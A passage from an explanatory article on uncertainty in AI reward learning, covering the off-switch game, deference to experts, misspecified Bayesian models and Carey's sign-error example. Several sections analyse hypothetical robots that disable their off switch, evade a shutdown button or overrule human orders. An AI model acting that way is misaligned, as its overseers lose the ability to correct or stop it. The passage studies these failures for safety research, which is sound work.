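| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human assistant's at 4.0. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other wrong ones without further prompting. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of representing uncertainty, because the two assistants were also trained differently. The imitator also learned from only a few recorded sessions with a human assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full training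 from human feedback, which is hard to apply to single moves in such a game.

### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Most reward models for chatbots are point estimates. They usually predict which of two answers a person will choose, using the exponential formula with β fixed at 1. Collecting people's comparisons is slow and expensive, so a reward model that represented its uncertainty could save a lot of work by limiting the comparisons to pairs it can learn from. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) reports that the original version of the method, from 2017, did this with an ensemble, selecting the pairs on which the members disagreed most.

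The idea did not transfer easily to language models. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. Picking 4,096 comparisons by disagreement worked no better than picking them at random. The ensemble's probabilities were well calibrated overall, but its disagreement was only weakly correlated with its actual error. The correlation rose from 0.25 with three members to a maximum of 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained language model.

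Later results are more encouraging. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) learned students' preferences over bundles from comparisons, and found that modelling uncertainty and using a suitable rule to choose questions doubled performance compared with every alternative tested. In theoretical work, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives a method whose total shortfall from the best policy grows at most polynomially, whereas the bounds for earlier methods could grow exponentially.

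The largest gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team that includes Benjamin Van Roy. The team added 100 small networks to the reward model of a nine-billion-parameter language model. Each was paired with a fixed random network, which kept the 100 networks from being too alike, much like the fixed part of an epinet. The language model wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and the program selected for feedback the pair for which the 100 predictions of the preferred answer varied most. When the task was to label a comment's sentiment, the program picked "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", a useless pair because both answers mean the same thing.

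This method performed as well with fewer than 20,000 comparisons as the usual approach did with 200,000. Some of the improvement came from updating both models as comparisons arrived, which helped even when the program chose pairs at random. The comparisons came from a larger AI model trained on human feedback, not directly from people. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold reduction in the comparisons needed at the scale of a million comparisons, but they got that figure by extending fitted curves far beyond the data.

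Their program uses the ensemble only to choose questions. The training signal is still the reward model's point estimate, so the language model learns from better-chosen comparisons but gets no information about how uncertain the reward model is about any given answer.

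## Why an uncertain agent lets a human switch it off

When an agent tracks how uncertain it is about a reward, that uncertainty can help it choose questions and also give it a reason to let someone stop it.

Most goals give an agent a reason to stay switched on. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once someone turns it off, so keeping people away from the switch helps it fetch the coffee, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people modify it or turn it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists four ways to make an agent corrigible. Designers can make it indifferent to the switch, keep it from learning that the switch exists, make it prefer to be off, or leave it uncertain about what the human wants. *The Off-Switch Game* analyses the last of these approaches.

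The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action, and U is the utility of that action for the human. The robot tries to maximise her utility, but it has only a probability distribution over the values U might have. She knows U for any action put to her, although she couldn't write down the general rule behind it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing her, for example by disabling the switch. The result is worth U.
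- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her its plan and wait. She then lets it go ahead, for a result of U, or switches it off, for a result of 0.

The robot's incentive to wait is the expected utility of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

incentive = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead.

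The result depends on the link between her choice and U. If lightning operated the switch instead, and left the robot running with probability p whatever the action was worth, waiting would have an expected utility of p × E[U]. This is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0, so the robot would gain nothing by waiting. Earlier work by Soares and colleagues (2015) did not use the human's choice as evidence, and could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off. The off-switch game is a small assistance game, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows how to treat the wider shutdown problem as an assistance game too.

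### The theorem for a rational human

A rational human lets the action go ahead if U is at least 0, and otherwise switches the robot off. The result of waiting is therefore U when U is positive and 0 when it is not, or max(U, 0) for short. The paper's first theorem follows in three steps:

1. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0.
2. The same must hold for the averages, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least E[U] and at least 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting at once or switching off.
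3. If the robot gives some probability to U being negative, waiting is strictly better than acting, because the human would stop a harmful action. If it gives some probability to U being positive, waiting is strictly better than switching off, because she would allow a useful one. A robot that thinks both are possible therefore has waiting as its only best choice.

The proof also gives the size of the incentive to wait. Waiting is better than acting by the probability of harm times the average size of the harm, and better than switching off by the probability of benefit times the average benefit. The incentive is the smaller of these two amounts.

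This result is close to Good's theorem, with the human's decision serving as free information about whether U is positive. The robot may be 99% sure its action is good and still do best by waiting. Waiting can also help a robot that knows exactly what the human likes but lacks a fact she has, such as that the road ahead has flooded. But the result assumes that she knows enough to judge the action, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds new incentives for the robot to disable the switch when she sees only part of the situation.

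### Booking a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). A software assistant could book its user into an expensive hotel. It doesn't know how much she would like the hotel at that price, and treats every value from −40 to 60 as equally likely. Booking at once therefore has an expected utility of 10.

If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the hotels she would approve are worth 30 on average. There is a 40% chance that she declines, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because the bookings she would decline are worth −20 on average, and preventing them avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8.

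With a range of −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The table includes other ranges of the same width.

| Range of possible values | Chance that she declines | Book at once | Ask first | Incentive to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 to 40 | 60% | −10 | 8 | 8 |
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
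| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 |
| 0 to 100 | 0% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In the first row, an assistant that couldn't ask would drop the plan, so the incentive is the difference between 8 and 0. In the lower rows, the incentive shrinks much faster than the chance of a refusal. When that chance falls from 40% to 10%, the incentive falls to a sixteenth of what it was, because the assistant also expects less harm from the bookings she would refuse.

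Under the theorem, any doubt gives the assistant some incentive to ask, but even a small penalty for asking can outweigh it. Russell points out that the user's time is valuable. If interrupting her reduces the payoff by 1, the assistant should still ask when the range is −40 to 60, but not when it is −10 to 90. With a range of this width and a positive average, it should ask only if the chance of a refusal is above about 14%. Russell thinks an assistant should behave this way, and that a user who is grumpy about interruptions shouldn't be surprised if it occasionally does something she dislikes.

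An agent that is certain of an action's value has no incentive to let a human decide. If an assistant is sure a booking is worth 10, it neither gains nor loses by asking a perfectly rational user. If the user mistakenly declines good bookings 5% of the time, asking has an expected value of only 9.5, so the assistant does better by booking without asking. This is harmless if the booking really is worth 10, but dangerous if the assistant is certain and wrong, which can happen when its model doesn't include the true value as a possibility.

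### When the human makes mistakes

*The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. Letting the toddler stop the car at will would be reckless. The car has little uncertainty that it should drive safely to the school, and the toddler would struggle to understand any problem with its driving, so a press of the switch would be poor evidence of one.

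The paper's second theorem weighs the robot's uncertainty against the human's errors. It assumes that the robot's beliefs about U follow a Gaussian curve with mean μ and variance σ². Then:

incentive = σ² × E[slope of π] − |μ| × P(correction)

In a correction, the human overrules the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, and the human corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, and the human corrects it by letting it go ahead.

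The last part, |μ| × P(correction), is the expected loss from corrections if they came at random. Each one would replace the robot's best guess with an option that is worse by |μ| on average. In the car, this loss is large because driving to school is clearly good, which makes μ high, and a toddler might well press the switch.

The first part is the benefit of corrections that respond to U. The slope of π measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action if it is slightly better for her. A toddler presses the switch about as often on a good drive as on a bad one, so the slope is nearly zero. If the human tends to stop the better actions, the slope is negative on average and the robot should never wait. The variance multiplies the slope because her judgement matters more when U could be very high or very low. The car's variance is small, so it would gain little from even a sensible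 passenger's corrections.

The formula comes from a standard identity for Gaussian quantities:

E[U × π(U)] = μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[slope of π]

Subtracting the value of the best alternative, which is μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise, gives the theorem.

If the human is noisily rational, she allows an action of utility U with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), which has slope π × (1 − π) / β. So her decisions are uninformative if β is large, because she is choosing almost at random. They are also uninformative if π is close to 0 for every value of U the robot thinks likely, or close to 1 for all of them, because the robot can then predict her decision.

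Suppose μ is 10 and β is 20. This human would mistakenly stop an action worth 10 about 38% of the time.

| Robot's standard deviation | Benefit of informed corrections | Cost if corrections were random | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.12 | 3.84 | −2.72 |
| 20 | 3.98 | 3.98 | 0 |
| 40 | 11.89 | 4.25 | 7.64 |

For a human of this kind, the formula implies that waiting is the better choice when σ² is greater than 2β|μ|. Here 2β|μ| is 400, so σ must be greater than 20. When σ is exactly 20, the actions she would stop are worth zero on average. If μ is 0, the robot has no reason to prefer acting over not acting, so it should wait however unreliable she is, unless she chooses completely at random.

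Wängberg and colleagues point out that real beliefs often aren't Gaussian and real errors often don't fit the exponential formula. They show that, for any beliefs and any pattern of errors, the robot needs only five numbers to choose its move. These are the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each case.

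For the hotel with a range of −40 to 60, suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the hotel is good or bad. Asking is then worth:

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 30 − 0.4 × ε × 20 = 18 − 26ε

Asking is worth more than the 10 from booking at once as long as the user is wrong less than 31% of the time. With a range of −10 to 90, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, where ε is her error rate, and is better than booking at once only if she is wrong less than 1.2% of the time. The more confident assistant would book without asking even a user who gives the right answer 98% of the time, and she is better off on average if its confidence is justified.

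### How much uncertainty to build in

Since uncertainty makes a robot more willing to wait, a designer might want to make it as uncertain as possible. *The Off-Switch Game* tests this with a simulation in which a designer programs a robot for a customer not yet known. The designer knows how preferences vary among customers, perhaps from market research, and the robot will get one noisy observation of what its customer wants. Bayes's rule then determines how uncertain the robot should be. The designer can make the robot more uncertain than that by programming it to treat the observation as noisier than it is.

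The robot's incentive to wait grew with the variance of its belief, but its average value to the customer was highest when that variance equalled the true posterior's. The paper concludes that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

Both kinds of error reduce the robot's value, as the example of a human with β = 20 shows. A robot with a mean of 10 waits for her if it believes its standard deviation is above 20, and acts if it believes it is below 20. The table gives the average utility she actually gets.

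| Correct standard deviation | Robot believes 10, so it acts | Robot believes 40, so it waits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 40 | 10 | 17.6 |

In the first row, the underconfident robot loses 2.7 because it keeps submitting mostly good actions to someone who often stops them. In the second, the overconfident robot loses 7.6 because it bypasses someone whose poor corrections would still have prevented some serious harm. It would also resist her attempts to switch it off. Whether the robot is right to defer therefore depends on whether its stated uncertainty is accurate, and a designer can't guarantee a good result by making it underconfident or overconfident.

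The trade-off gets worse when the robot has more actions to choose from, because it must decide which one to propose, and a robot that discounts its evidence chooses badly. Suppose exactly one hotel suits the user. Booking it is worth 60 and booking any other is worth −10. She has given the robot a hint that identifies the right hotel 90% of the time.

An assistant that follows the hint and then asks the user expects 0.9 × 60 = 54. Booking without asking is worth 53, so its incentive to ask is 1. A designer could strengthen the incentive by making the assistant treat the hint as worthless, so that it proposes a hotel at random. With two hotels in town, the incentive rises to 5, but the value of asking drops to 30. With ten hotels, the incentive rises only to 6, while the value of asking drops to 6. The user can refuse a bad hotel, but under the rules of the game she can't replace it with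 a better one.

In the simulation, too, raising the incentive to a given level reduced the robot's value more when the robot had more actions available. According to the paper, human oversight will therefore be harder to maintain as AI systems make more complex decisions.

### When to let an expert decide

Philosophers have asked a more general version of the robot's question: when should a person rely on an expert? *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that deferring to an expert means preferring, for any decision, to have it made with the expert's probabilities instead of your own. The paper compares this to giving someone power of attorney. The expert uses their own probabilities but your utilities, as the human and the robot in the off-switch game care about the same U.

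Reflection, the best-known rule for deference, is too strict because it requires you to adopt an expert's probabilities as your own once you learn them. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 75% chance before every rainy day and a 25% chance before every dry one. Someone who knows this record should be certain of rain on hearing 75%, so they shouldn't adopt the forecast. But if they would otherwise give rain a 50% chance every day, they lose nothing by letting the forecaster decide any bet on the weather, and they often gain.

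Reflection also rules out deferring to experts who doubt their own expertise. Suppose the best-informed person in a room is only 80% sure of being the best informed. If you assume they are, you must be 100% sure of something they are only 80% sure of, so you can't share all of their opinions.

A common repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. In their example, there are two possibilities, and the expert always gives 80% probability to the false one. If the expert learned that they were the expert, they would know which possibility was true, so an undecided person can satisfy the rule. But that person would lose every even-odds bet the expert placed for them.

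Their own condition, Total Trust, lies between these two. For every quantity X and every number t:

E[X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t

If you learn only that the expert's estimate is at least some number, your own estimate should be at least that number, and the same must hold for "at most". Dorst and colleagues prove that you satisfy this condition exactly when, in every possible choice, you would prefer the expert's decision to your own or be indifferent between them.

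The forecaster who says 75% and 25% passes the test for questions about rain, but an overconfident one fails it. Suppose a forecaster says 99% on half the days and 1% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. If a bet wins 1 when it rains and loses 19 when it doesn't, the forecaster would take it on every 99% day and lose 1 on average, while someone who gave rain a 50% chance would turn it down. The forecaster would still judge many other bets better than that person.

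Trusting an expert on every yes-or-no question isn't enough reason to let the expert decide for you. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possibilities, to which you assign 17%, 56% and 27%. A gamble pays 29, −3 or −13 in the three cases, so you expect to lose 0.26. You don't know the expert's exact probabilities, but the gamble has a positive expected value under every set you consider possible, so the expert is sure to take it. You would rather decide for yourself, even though you trust the expert on each separate proposition. This matters for an agent choosing between actions, because it has to estimate how good or bad they are as well as how likely they are to succeed.

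Part of the proof is short. Suppose Total Trust fails, so that when the expert's estimate of X is at least t, you expect X to be less than t. If you let the expert choose between X and a fixed payment just below t, the expert takes X in exactly the cases where you expect it to be worth less than the payment. You would do better by always taking the payment yourself.

The other direction is harder in general but easy with only two options, A and B. Let X be the utility of A minus the utility of B. The expert picks A when their estimate of X is positive and B when it is negative. By Total Trust with t = 0, you expect A to be at least as good as B when the expert picks A, and no better than B when the expert picks B. So letting the expert choose is at least as good as always taking A or always taking B.

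In the off-switch game, A is going ahead, B is switching off, and X is U. A rational human who knows U acts as an expert whose estimates are always exact, so the game's first theorem is a special case of this argument. The robot has no reason to bypass even an imperfect human, as long as the actions she would allow are good on average and the ones she would stop are bad on average. She can meet that condition even if she is unsure of her own judgement.

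Dorst and colleagues also prove that you should trust an expert about a quantity exactly when you expect their estimate to score better than yours under every proper scoring rule for estimates, unless you are certain the two estimates are equal. Doing better under one rule isn't enough. The overconfident forecaster has a better Brier score (about 0.10) than someone who always says 50% (0.25), but would still lose money on the bet at 19 to 1.

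Few experts deserve this trust on every subject. Dorst and colleagues point out that you might defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. A robot can limit its deference in the same way. The car might let the toddler choose the music, but reserve the decision to stop on a motorway for itself or an adult who can see the road.

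## When the true answer is missing from the agent's model

The robot in the off-switch game waits because it gives some probability to its action being harmful. It can do that only if its model includes a hypothesis under which the action is harmful. A Bayesian agent divides all its probability among the hypotheses it has, and Bayes's rule moves probability between them but never adds a new hypothesis. Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true. An agent with such a model can follow Bayes's rule correctly and still become nearly certain of something false.

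Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, 40% heads and 70% heads, and thinks them equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 40% by 4/7, and each tail multiplies them by 2. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds are:

(4/7)^50 × 2^50 = (8/7)^50 ≈ 794 to 1

The agent is now 99.9% sure that the coin lands heads 40% of the time. It will pay 55 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar on tails. It expects to gain about 5 cents, but because the coin is fair, it will lose 5 cents on average. It would pay only about 0.03 cents to learn which of its two hypotheses is true. More tosses make it more confident. After 1,000 tosses, half of them heads, its odds in favor of the 40% hypothesis are about 10^29 to 1.

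### Where the probability goes

In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. This set contains only the truth if the model is correct, but it can contain several hypotheses if the model is incorrect, and the posterior may then never settle on one.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that the posterior gathers around the hypothesis closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is how much worse a hypothesis's average logarithmic score is than that of the true probabilities. For the fair coin, it is 0.020 per toss for the 40% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 70% hypothesis. The difference of 0.067 adds up to about 6.7 over 100 tosses, which gives the earlier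 odds of e^6.7, or roughly 800 to 1.

If the agent's hypotheses are 40% and 60% instead, both are equally far from the truth. The odds then depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. After 10,000 tosses, a difference of 100 is ordinary, and it gives odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1. But the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the agent never stops moving between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. If an agent's choices affect what it observes, its changing beliefs also change its data. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) note in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that the actions of such agents in some cases never settle.

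A wrong model can still give the right answer to the question that matters. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner fitting a curve can assume Gaussian errors and still find the right curve when the errors are not Gaussian. However, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts, not how much harm its mistakes cause. The hypothesis closest to the truth by this measure may predict almost everything well and still be wrong about a rare case where a mistake does serious harm.

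### Certain of reaching the truth

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) found a related overconfidence in agents whose models leave nothing out. The agent sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. It gives a nonzero probability to every possible opening run of digits. It succeeds if, from some point on, its probability for "periodic" stays on the correct side of 50%.

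An opponent can defeat any agent that never closes the question for good:

1. Show digits until the agent thinks the sequence is at least as likely as not to be periodic.
2. Continue with a non-periodic sequence that starts with the same digits, until the agent changes its mind.
3. Switch to a periodic sequence that starts with all the digits so far, until the agent changes its mind back. Then return to step 2.

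An agent that settles the question will be wrong about some sequences too, because any finite run of digits can continue either way. So every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, and moving a little probability onto those sequences produces a prior that fails on others. Yet each prior assigns probability zero to the set of sequences on which it fails. Belot objects that this rules out reasonable modesty, since anyone who uses such a prior must assign probability zero to being fooled in the long run.

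The replies mostly give up some part of the standard theory. Elga (2015) argues in *Bayesian humility* that the charge does not apply to Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the axiom that lets them add up the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities. *For Bayesians, rational modesty requires imprecision* (2015) accepts the argument against single probability distributions but says it does not neatly extend to sets of them. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues that the worry largely goes away for a large but finite number of observations. This last reply matters most for a working agent, which never sees an infinite sequence. Such an agent can allow for being wrong today, but it can divide that doubt only among the hypotheses it has.

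### A sign error that no order can correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a missing hypothesis can stop a robot from deferring to a human. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human's parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the robot what to do. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error that causes the robot to believe the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

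The faulty robot is just as uncertain about θ as a working one, and it treats orders as evidence about θ. But the risky action looks better to it under both values of θ, so no order can change its choice. In half of the faulty cases, θ is 1 and the human loses 50. This happens in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since nobody can win more than 2 in a game, the average result is negative whatever the human does.

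An ordinary off switch doesn't help. Switching off is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from going ahead, so it has no reason to wait.

Carey made up these numbers, and the result depends on them. If q is the probability of a sign error, the best possible average result is 1.5 − 25.5q, which is negative only when q is above about 6%. But if the loss from the bad outcome is 5,000 instead of 50, an error probability of 0.06% is enough to make the average negative.

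Carey next makes the robot shut down automatically when told to. The human can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that takes the risky one. Working robots earn a reward of 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. This safeguard fails if the robot can avoid the state in which the shutdown button works. A faulty robot accounts for the fact that people sometimes give mistaken orders, so it expects a higher reward from avoiding that state.

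| Design | Can the human come out ahead on average? |
|---|---|
| Robot decides whether to obey the off switch | No |
| Automatic shutdown, no way round the button | Yes, by 0.9 |
| Automatic shutdown, with a way round | No |
| The same, plus a large reward for shutting down | No: working robots shut down too, and the average is 0 |
| The same, but with a reward equal to what the robot expects from continuing, and a small penalty for going round | Yes |
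| The same compensation, but with a small gain from going round | No |

The gain in the last row could be as small as reusing the button's parts. Carey concludes that a shutdown button should depend on a small module whose code engineers can verify, even if the rest of the system has serious errors. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but leaves it to future work.

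### Robots that obey too little

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied less drastic errors. In its model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take an action, and the robot decides whether to obey. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as price and distance. The human knows the weights, while the robot infers them from the orders.

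If the robot's model is correct, the best robot obeys blindly if and only if the human is perfectly rational. With a rational human, the robot's posterior contains only weights that make every order she has given the best available action, so the robot cannot improve on her latest order. If she sometimes errs, the robot eventually learns the weights well enough to recognise her mistakes, and can do better by overruling them. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains, but the more slowly it learns the weights.

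These gains depend on the robot having the right features. Suppose three hotels charge 100, 150 and 200 a night and are 1, 2 and 3 kilometres from the station. Whatever weights the robot gives to price and distance, the middle hotel's score is halfway between the other two, so it can never be the single best choice. The user chooses it because it is the only one with a lift. A robot whose model doesn't include lifts can only conclude that she made a mistake or doesn't care which hotel she gets.

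Milli and colleagues simulated the same problem with ten actions and ten relevant features. Robots that lacked some of the features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the true model. They still did better than the blindly obedient robot, because they could learn that the extra features didn't matter. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features instead of too few.

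Errors about the human's rationality can matter less. For robots that use the weights that make the orders most probable, without a prior, a wrong β in the noisily rational formula multiplies all the weights by the same number and leaves the best action unchanged. For a fully Bayesian robot, a wrong β can change the best action, because β determines how much the orders count against its prior. This is why the garage robot read too much into the owner leaving a box under a drip.

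To detect missing features, Milli and colleagues add a trial period:

1. For a fixed number of rounds, the robot obeys every order.
2. In each round, it also works out which weights best explain that single order, and checks whether they would have led it to choose the same action. If it has the right features, they nearly always should.
3. If they often don't, the robot obeys from then on. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimates.

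With a trial of ten orders, the test helped robots that lacked features and did not hurt robots that had the right ones. In the hotel example, an order for the middle hotel would fail the test.

Carey points out an error that the trial would not catch. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one when it means to do either. During the trial, it sees the human choose "the action" every time, as it predicted. Afterwards, it always performs the bad version. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never obey an order to shut down.

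Research on reward learning has continued to relax one assumption at a time. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard models of human behaviour as misspecified in most applications, and examines how much error each can tolerate. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, to cover people who are still learning. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows for an expert whose behaviour the learner cannot reproduce, but still assumes that the true reward function is one of the learner's candidates.

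*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers experts who are slightly mistaken about their task, or more or less erratic than the learner assumes. It proves that the learned reward function carries over to new settings about as well as the expert's own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error. If only the assumed level of randomness is wrong, the expert's shortfall grows with the square of the mismatch, so small mismatches have little effect. Carey's sign error is large by comparison, since it ranks the worst outcome as the best.

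### Adding more hypotheses

The most direct remedy is to include the missing possibility. Suppose Carey's faulty robot gave a 10% probability to its own sign being wrong, and knew that the human gives a mistaken order one time in a hundred. An order to shut down would raise its probability of a −50 outcome from 5% to 84%, so it would obey. To obey, it would need to start with at least a 1.1% probability of a sign error. Below that, the chance of gaining 54 would outweigh the warning.

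But somebody has to think of sign errors first. Carey mentions faulty priors and discount rates (how much less a later reward counts) as other possible mistakes, and argues that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Computing with so many possibilities is intractable. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) also note in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that no prior can include every possible truth, even in theory.

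A wide prior can also fail. Belot recounts results by the statistician David Freedman about processes with infinitely many possible outcomes. In this setting, a prior can give some probability to every region around the truth and still lead the agent to a specific false hypothesis as evidence accumulates. Most priors that spread their probability everywhere fail for most hypotheses, in a topological sense of "most".

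### Reserving probability for "something else"

An agent that can't list every hypothesis might set aside some probability for the ones it has not thought of. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested this in a 1962 discussion, part of which appears in Barnard (2015), *The “catch-all” factor*. George Barnard asked in reply how probable it is that a penny lands heads given "something else". Without an answer, the agent cannot use Bayes's rule to update the reserved probability.

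Lindley, who named Cromwell's rule, was also there. He said that all probabilities are conditional on the hypotheses suggested so far, and that a good new one can be added when it turns up. Barnard objected that someone can safely bet on such probabilities only if the condition is true. Egon Pearson summarized Lindley's position as "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

Reserving probability for "something else" can work if the agent specifies what that hypothesis predicts. Suppose the agent with the 40% and 70% hypotheses reserves 1% for "something else", and takes this to mean that every bias of the coin is equally likely. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, the reserved share has risen only to about 2%. After 1,000 tosses, again half heads, it is nearly 600,000 times as probable as the 40% hypothesis. But the added hypothesis covers only fixed biases, so the agent would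 still miss a pattern such as strict alternation.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, leave the content of the missing hypothesis open. In their example, a food inspector believes that 1% of dishes carry salmonella in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all five test positive. This result favours the careless kitchen over the careful one by 3.2 million to 1. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. Five positives are about 3,000 times more probable if the strips are contaminated than if the kitchen is careless.

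In this scheme, the reserved share has an unspecified prior and likelihood. When the inspector thinks of the contaminated strips, she gives that hypothesis some of the reserved probability and keeps the old hypotheses in the same proportions to each other. She can then count the five positive tests as evidence for the new hypothesis.

Sterkenburg and de Heide show that this scheme lacks a guarantee that ordinary Bayesian learning has. Even after somebody proposes the true hypothesis, the agent may not converge on it, because people can keep proposing false hypotheses tailored to fit the past data. Their fix is to ignore how well a new hypothesis fits old data, so that only later observations can support it. The drawback is that the inspector's five positive tests would no longer count in favour of contaminated strips, and she would have to test more dishes.

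Neither scheme indicates when to look for a new hypothesis. *Certainly Strange* (de Wolff, van Rooij and Kwisthout, 2021) explains why this is hard for a probability model. To conclude that it lacks a concept, an agent would have to compare the probabilities of concepts in its model with those of concepts outside it. Researchers often use entropy as a substitute, but de Wolff and colleagues argue that it measures something different. In the coin example, the entropy of the agent's beliefs falls from 0.69 to 0.01 over 100 tosses, although both of its hypotheses are false.

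### Checking the model against the data

An agent can also check how well its favourite hypothesis predicts the data. The odds between its two hypotheses don't measure this, because they only compare one with the other. When the agent is 99.9% sure that the coin lands heads 40% of the time, that hypothesis gives only about a 3% chance of 50 or more heads in 100 tosses. After 1,000 tosses, the number of heads is more than six standard deviations above what the hypothesis predicts.

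Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that checks of a model against data are crucial to good statistical work but fall outside the Bayesian theory of how evidence supports hypotheses. Gelman (2008), in *Comment*, recommends assuming from the start that the model is wrong and using checks to find where it differs from the data. These checks don't require a list of alternatives, so they can reveal problems that nobody has a hypothesis for.

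A check of a model's fit can find only the kinds of error it looks for. Counting heads, for example, will not expose a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails. A robot that learns what people want never observes the true reward function, so it can check only its predictions of what they do. Carey's faulty robot expects people to order a shutdown only by mistake, so receiving such an order is strong evidence that something is wrong with its model. But the robot sees no benefit in stopping to investigate. A designer would have to build in a rule that makes it stop when it receives an unexpected order, much as Milli and colleagues' test makes a robot obey when its model fits badly.

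### Planning for the worst case

An agent with imprecise probabilities keeps a set of distributions and can judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. If the coin agent keeps both 40% and 70% heads in its set, unweighted, the lowest chance of tails is 30%. Judging by that chance, it would refuse to pay 55 cents for the ticket that returns a dollar on tails, and so avoid the loss. But it would also refuse to pay 45 cents, a price at which it would gain 5 cents on average.

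Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a learning agent of this kind. It uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them and worst-case reasoning elsewhere. After each observation, it also records the value it would have earned had things gone differently, to keep its later choices consistent with its original plan. In a test where the agents had no basis for a prior, its largest shortfall from the best possible result was smaller than that of standard agents. Aryal and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and it covers only small problems in which the agent's actions do not change its situation.

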